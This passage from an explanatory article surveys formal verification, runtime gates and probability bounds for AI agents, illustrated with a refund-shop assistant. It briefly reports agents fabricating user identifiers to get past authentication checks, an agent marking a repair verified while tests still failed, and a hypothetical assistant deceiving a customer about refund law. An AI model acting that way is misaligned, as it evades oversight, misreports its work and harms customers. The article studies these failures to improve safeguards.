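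The tests were small and mostly simulated. In the first experiment, the reference program accepted all 20 legitimate cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. These cases were constructed and used no real payments or working credentials. A second experiment used real containers (isolated programs) on one computer. Both legitimate cases ran to completion, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised start. No language model chose the actions in that experiment.

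The information that resolution needs might be hard to get in a real deployment. Zhu and Wang checked 32 published items, from four protocols for payments, commerce and agent communication and from one benchmark, for 39 kinds of information. Of the 1,248 possible entries, 1,230 were unavailable. Each type of resource would therefore need its own program to query the provider.

Agents can also receive permissions from each other. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that passing on a permission is easy but narrowing it first is hard. If the shop's assistant asks a second agent to refund one order, it should hand over permission to refund only that order. But if the payment key can't be limited to one order, the second agent will be able to refund any order.

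### Who can ever obtain a right

Computer scientists have used an access matrix to study questions such as whether a given program could ever obtain the payment key. The matrix is a table with a row for each person or program, a column for each thing they might use, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands can change the table, for example by letting the owner of a key share it with another program or by creating a new account.

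Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that it is undecidable in general whether a given right can ever reach someone who shouldn't have it. No algorithm can answer correctly for every table of permissions and every set of commands that change it. Their proof uses the table as the memory of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The commands carry out the machine's steps, and the right leaks exactly when the machine reaches a chosen state. An algorithm that could predict every leak could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

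The construction needs a table that can grow without limit. If the shop has a fixed set of programs, employees and keys, the table has only finitely many possible versions, and a computer can in principle search them all. An agent that can create accounts, credentials and further agents removes that limit. Zhu and Wang keep their checks decidable by accepting only registered resource types and rules that a program can always finish evaluating. The broker checks each new resource before the agent can use it, so it doesn't have to predict every right an agent might obtain.

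## Behaviour whose meaning the verified property does not capture

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do the wrong thing. Agenra's monitor, for example, let the agent send Alice a decoy that satisfied every rule about sources and counts. An agent's semantic behaviour is what its outputs mean or bring about, as opposed to their type, destination or count, and it includes whether a message misleads its reader.

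Suppose the online shop has proved that it never refunds an order twice, never pays back more than the purchase price and only pays the account the customer used. Each of these refunds satisfies all three rules and is still wrong:

1. The refund is undeserved. A customer dislikes the colour of a lamp, and the assistant mistakes the complaint for a report of damage.
2. The customer's story is false. The customer dropped the lamp and writes that it arrived broken.
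3. The explanation is deceptive. The assistant refunds half the price and tells the customer that the law allows no more.
4. The order of payment is wrong. The account can cover only some of the day's refunds, and the assistant pays for a scratched vase before a refund that another customer needs to buy medicine.

### What a new rule could catch

| Problem | What a gate could check | What someone has to judge |
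|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refund | Whether the customer complained within 30 days of delivery | Whether the complaint describes a defect |
| False story | Whether the warehouse has received and inspected the lamp | What broke the lamp |
| Deceptive explanation | Whether the amount in the message equals the amount paid | What the customer will believe after reading it |
| Wrong order | Whether a more urgent claim is still waiting | How urgent each claim is |

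The false story is partly a problem of evidence. An honest customer and a liar can send the same words and the same photograph, so by Huang's result about cases that look alike, no checker given only the complaint can be right about both, however well it interprets language. Inspecting the returned lamp might help tell them apart.

The deceptive explanation is harder to catch with a rule. A ban on false statements about the law wouldn't cover "most customers accept half", which may be true but suggests that a full refund isn't available. The shop could restrict the assistant to sentences a lawyer has approved, with blanks that the gate fills from the database. The assistant then couldn't invent a deceptive explanation, but it also couldn't answer any question the lawyer didn't foresee.

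For all four refunds, the shop could add a variable that stores somebody's judgement. Let $D$ mean that a refund is deserved, and let $v$ be the verdict that the gate reads. A proof can establish that the gate pays only if $v$ is true, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{paid} \wedge \neg D) \le \Pr(v \wedge \neg D).$$

If 10% of claims are undeserved and the judge wrongly accepts 3% of those, at most 0.3% of all claims lead to an undeserved refund. The proof guarantees that the gate never pays without a favourable verdict, but it does not make the verdicts more accurate.

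An agent may pass a check without fulfilling the check's purpose. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment on τ-bench in which a verifier blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks.

### Translating a policy into logic

Companies already have written policies, so a language model could translate them into rules for a gate. In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the instructions that open-source developers write for coding agents. In 90% of the projects, the instructions included rules about order, such as running the tests before committing code. More than 40% had nested or conditional rules.

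FAVA turns such instructions into decisions in four steps. A language model first fills in a form with the task's purpose, the data to protect, the actions, the obligations and the destinations. An ordinary program converts the form into a graph of how data can flow. A logical solver then checks the graph for forbidden flows, and a gate allows or blocks the action.

Let $H[v,\ell]$ mean that data with label $\ell$ reaches step $v$, and $A[v,c]$ that step $v$ has permission to do $c$. The rule against sending secrets over the network becomes

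$$\forall v:\; \neg\big(H[v,\mathit{secret}] \wedge A[v,\mathit{send}]\big).$$

The solver enforces this formula correctly for any graph it receives. But if the language model doesn't label a customer list as secret, $H$ is false and the solver allows the agent to send the list. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim a formal guarantee only once the evidence is in the graph.

They tested FAVA on 801 cases.

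| Test set | Forbidden actions blocked | Harmless actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OctoBench (coding instructions) | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 |
| OpenAgentSafety (agent tasks in plain language) | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 |
| ActPlane, recorded runs | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 |

FAVA decided 725 cases correctly, or 90.5%. It scored perfectly on the recorded runs, but these barely test translation because the benchmark supplied the evidence about what had happened. In the first two sets, where the language model had to interpret plain language, FAVA decided 500 of 576 cases correctly, fewer than the 504 that a gate refusing everything would have got right.

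FAVA's 76 errors comprise 69 harmless actions blocked and 7 forbidden ones allowed. Some of the wrong refusals are deliberate caution, since FAVA blocks anything that still looks sensitive or ambiguous after the solver finds no violation. Zhang and colleagues trace the errors to three kinds of mistranslation:

- The language model treats harmless text as dangerous. In one case an agent quoted an insult in an apology, and FAVA blocked the apology as abusive.
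- It misses a rule. In another case the form left out a project's testing and export requirements, so the solver allowed an action that broke them.
- It misidentifies the destination, for example by treating a local operation as a message to an outsider.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the labels from the graph, the solver had nothing left to enforce, and FAVA's accuracy on all four test sets fell to exactly the level achieved without a gate.

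### From an instruction to a plan

*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) translates each user's instruction separately. A language model writes the goal in the logic programming language Prolog, and a second call to a model divides the goal into steps. Each step has a precondition, which must hold before it, and a postcondition, which should hold after it. A verifier checks the agent's actions against this plan.

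Their running example is "Transfer \$500 to Alice if my balance exceeds \$1000." The first translation records the threshold of \$1,000. The plan then has two steps:

| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Check the balance | None | The balance is known |
| Transfer \$500 to Alice, after the user confirms | The balance is known | The transfer is complete |

The plan omits the user's condition. If the account held \$600, the verifier would find the precondition satisfied and ask the user to confirm the transfer. The Prolog interpreter can't detect this error because the plan is valid Prolog. In the refund shop, a translator could likewise drop the exception from "refund broken goods unless the customer broke them", and a proof would then confirm that the gate follows the wrong rule.

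Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks in a simulated environment, and another language model scored the results. The share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The verifier sent back 27% of proposed actions, mostly because the agent had skipped a step or tried to finish too early. The agent found an acceptable alternative in 68% of these cases. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper names GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model in some places and the stronger o1 in another.

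These results show that a rough specification can improve an agent's behaviour, but they are not a guarantee. After three failed revisions, the agent may still carry out its last proposed action, unless that action would end the task. Batole and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier enforces the translated specification even when it differs from what the user wanted, but they don't count how many of the remaining failures came from translation.

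The Planetarium benchmark measures translation errors separately. Models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, and the benchmark compares each translation with a known correct answer. Dantas and colleagues report that GPT-4o's output had valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best model trained specifically for the task reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures probably overstate how often current models make such mistakes. The mistakes are still hard to detect, because a company translating its own policy has no correct answer to compare with.

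### Assuming that each step can succeed

Another approach is to assume that the language model can do each small task and prove that the tasks fit together. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's workflow in Lean as a graph of steps. A language model writes each step's precondition and postcondition from the instructions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish everything a later one needs.

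The proof relies on an assumption called *LLMExec*. Let $\Pi$ be the information available before step $i$ and $\Pi'$ the information after it. The assumption is that

$$\Pi \models pre_i \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \Pi':\; \Pi' \text{ is a possible result of step } i \text{ and } \Pi' \models post_i.$$

The assumption is that if the precondition holds, the model *can* produce a result that satisfies the postcondition. A safety guarantee would need every possible result to satisfy it. The assumption would be true even of a step that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step workflow still succeeds only about 60% of the time.

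Suppose the shop's workflow has one step that decides whether a complaint is justified and another that pays. If the first step's postcondition is "the verdict is correct", Lean can confirm that the workflow pays only after a correct verdict. But the proof assumes that the model can reach a correct verdict, which is what the owner was worried about. The PocketFlow theorem instead allows the model to output anything, so it can cover file paths and tool names but not the quality of a verdict.

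Lean4Agent does find real design errors. In one workflow for fixing software, the steps had no access to the conversation history, although a later step needed evidence from an earlier one. In another, for multiple-choice questions, the model judged the options one after another in the same conversation, so its judgment of one could affect its judgment of the next.

To test whether such checks matter, Wang and colleagues generated 40 workflows with Claude Opus 4.6 and randomly chose three that passed verification and three that failed. Five other models then used these six workflows on 50 difficult software problems and 100 questions about AI papers.

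| Task | Solved with workflows that passed | Solved with workflows that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Software problems | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| Questions about papers | 36.6% | 27.5% |

This is evidence that the checks pick out better workflows, but each group had only three workflows, so some of the difference may come from other features. For example, the workflows that passed for software also tended to have better retry rules. The workflows that passed still left about 42% of the software problems and 63% of the questions unsolved.

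When a verified workflow fails, Wang and colleagues look for the cause by rechecking the postconditions against the recorded run. They use Lean or other programs where they can, and a language model where a condition is stated only in words. In one case, the agent had marked a repair as verified although tests were still failing. Revising workflows after such checks raised the share of software problems solved from 56.9% to 64.4%, but the revision process also used feedback from the software tests, and some revisions didn't use the formal checks.

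### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

Instead of assuming that a model's answers are acceptable, researchers can calculate how likely they are to be. *BEAVER* does this for one prompt at a time. A language model writes an answer token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a complete answer $s = t_1 \ldots t_n$ to the prompt $p$ is therefore

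$$\mu(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid p,\, t_1 \ldots t_{i-1}).$$

BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers and always extends the most probable unfinished one. When an answer is complete, a program called the oracle marks it as good or bad. At any point, the probability of a good answer lies between

$$P_{\mathrm{low}} = \sum_{s \text{ good}} \mu(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\mathrm{high}} = 1 - \sum_{s \text{ bad}} \mu(s).$$

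For example, if the good answers found so far have a total probability of 0.70 and the bad ones 0.12, the model gives a good answer with a probability between 0.70 and 0.88. The remaining 0.18 belongs to answers that BEAVER hasn't resolved. If the shop requires at least 0.90, BEAVER can already certify the prompt as risky.

BEAVER's experiments used this threshold of 0.90 with prompts designed to provoke bad answers. In the toxic-language test, BEAVER classified 279 of 300 prompts as risky for Llama-3.3-70B, one as safe and 20 as undecided. For Qwen3-30B, it classified 93 as risky, 74 as safe and 133 as undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes, but answers in this test were limited to 32 tokens, which is too short for many customer-service replies. The guarantee also covers only one way of sampling from the model.

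The oracle determines what the bound means. In the toxicity test, the oracle was the program Detoxify, so the bound applies to the probability that Detoxify accepts the answer. To use BEAVER to check for deceptive explanations, the shop would need a program that recognises deception. BEAVER could then calculate how often that program would flag an explanation, but not how often it would be wrong.

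BEAVER tested the practice of judging an answer's safety from the model's reasoning, using two reasoning models that write code. When the draft code in a chain of reasoning passed a security check, the distribution of final answers was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

### When real prompts differ

Researchers cover more than one prompt by drawing prompts at random from a distribution they have described. BEAVER's tests with 300 random prompts showed, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the prompts in a set designed to extract private e-mail addresses were risky for each of five models. This conclusion about the set is statistical, even though the calculation for each prompt is exact.

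In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) provide a programming language for describing such distributions. In one test, they created driving scenes in a simulator and put yes-or-no questions about them to two small vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of correct answers, each based on 200 scenes.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
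|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |

A certificate for clear weather doesn't show whether a model will do better or worse in rain. On the question about right turns, Qwen2-VL was correct 83.2% of the time in clear weather and 6.0% in rain. If it rained in a fifth of real scenes, overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 83.2% + 0.2 × 6.0%, or about 68%, well below the interval certified for clear weather.

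The questions can also be too easy to answer correctly. The correct answer to the question about right turns was always "yes", so a model that said "yes" to everything would have scored 100%. Chaudhary and colleagues use this question to detect imaginary obstacles, but a high score doesn't show that the model can recognise a real one.

If a deployer knows roughly how many prompts fall outside the certified distribution, the effect is easy to bound. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer within the distribution and $\lambda$ the share of real prompts from elsewhere. Without any information about those prompts, the overall probability lies between

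$$(1-\lambda)\,p \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, this range is about 94% to 99%. But an attacker can choose every prompt, so $\lambda = 1$ for that attacker's messages and the bounds become 0 and 1. A proof that assumes arbitrary output doesn't have this weakness.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about what AI systems do to the world as well as about their software. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that the only path to controllable advanced AI is to prove that it complies with human specifications. They expected AI to find these proofs, which people could then check without trusting the AI.

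In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small demonstration in which software extracted the addition algorithm a neural network had learned and rewrote it in Python. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the algorithm works for all numbers, including those the network never saw in training. Tegmark also proposed banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans selling drugs without them.

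David Dalrymple and colleagues gave the wider programme a common definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its environment;
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

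The world model must include all future effects that matter to the specification, but it can leave out others. Where possible, it should allow for more outcomes than can really occur.

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. According to Dickson, engineers have understood these limits for decades, but leading supporters of verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

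Omohundro replied to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepting most of its specific points but not its conclusion. He agreed that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expected much more powerful adversaries and AI systems far better at mathematics within a decade, so past experience might be a poor guide.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues against the most ambitious proposals, which would require a formal model of biology. Biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and the calculations would involve quantum chemistry. It supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this could replace work on the safety of general-purpose AI, partly because developers who gave up general-purpose AI couldn't compete.

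Omohundro's prediction about mathematics has held up well. Agents produced the xv6 proof with few resources, so the resources that earlier proofs required are now a weaker argument against the programme. Dickson's main objection still applies, because making proofs easier to produce doesn't make a world model more accurate.

Recent proposals model less of the world. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, set out a research agenda for machines such as self-driving cars. They would have a neural network build an explicit model of the scene, with objects, positions and degrees of uncertainty, and apply formal reasoning to that model. A verified backup controller would take over when a monitor detects danger. They acknowledge that the scene model can be wrong, because sensor errors carry over into it and better perception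 can't remove all the uncertainty. They want each component to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail.

A world model of the refund shop's payment account needs only a few variables, and the owner can compare it with the bank's records. A world model for the deceptive explanation would have to predict what a customer will believe after reading a message. Allowing for more outcomes than can really occur doesn't help much here, because if the model lets a customer draw any conclusion from any message, every message might deceive and the verifier has to reject them all.

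An assistant that sends no messages would then satisfy the specification. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, requires both a lower and an upper limit on behaviour to exclude such systems:

$$L_{\min} \subseteq L_{\mathrm{system}} \subseteq L_{\max}.$$

$L_{\min}$ contains the behaviours that the system must be able to produce, $L_{\mathrm{system}}$ those it can produce and $L_{\max}$ those it is allowed to produce. In the shop, $L_{\min}$ might include giving a full refund with a correct explanation to a customer whose lamp arrived broken. Once someone has defined $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$, Lean can check whether a model of the assistant can produce everything in $L_{\min}$ and nothing outside $L_{\max}$. Gopinath leaves the choice of both sets to people and institutions, so the owner would still have to decide how complete an explanation must be and whose refund comes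 first.
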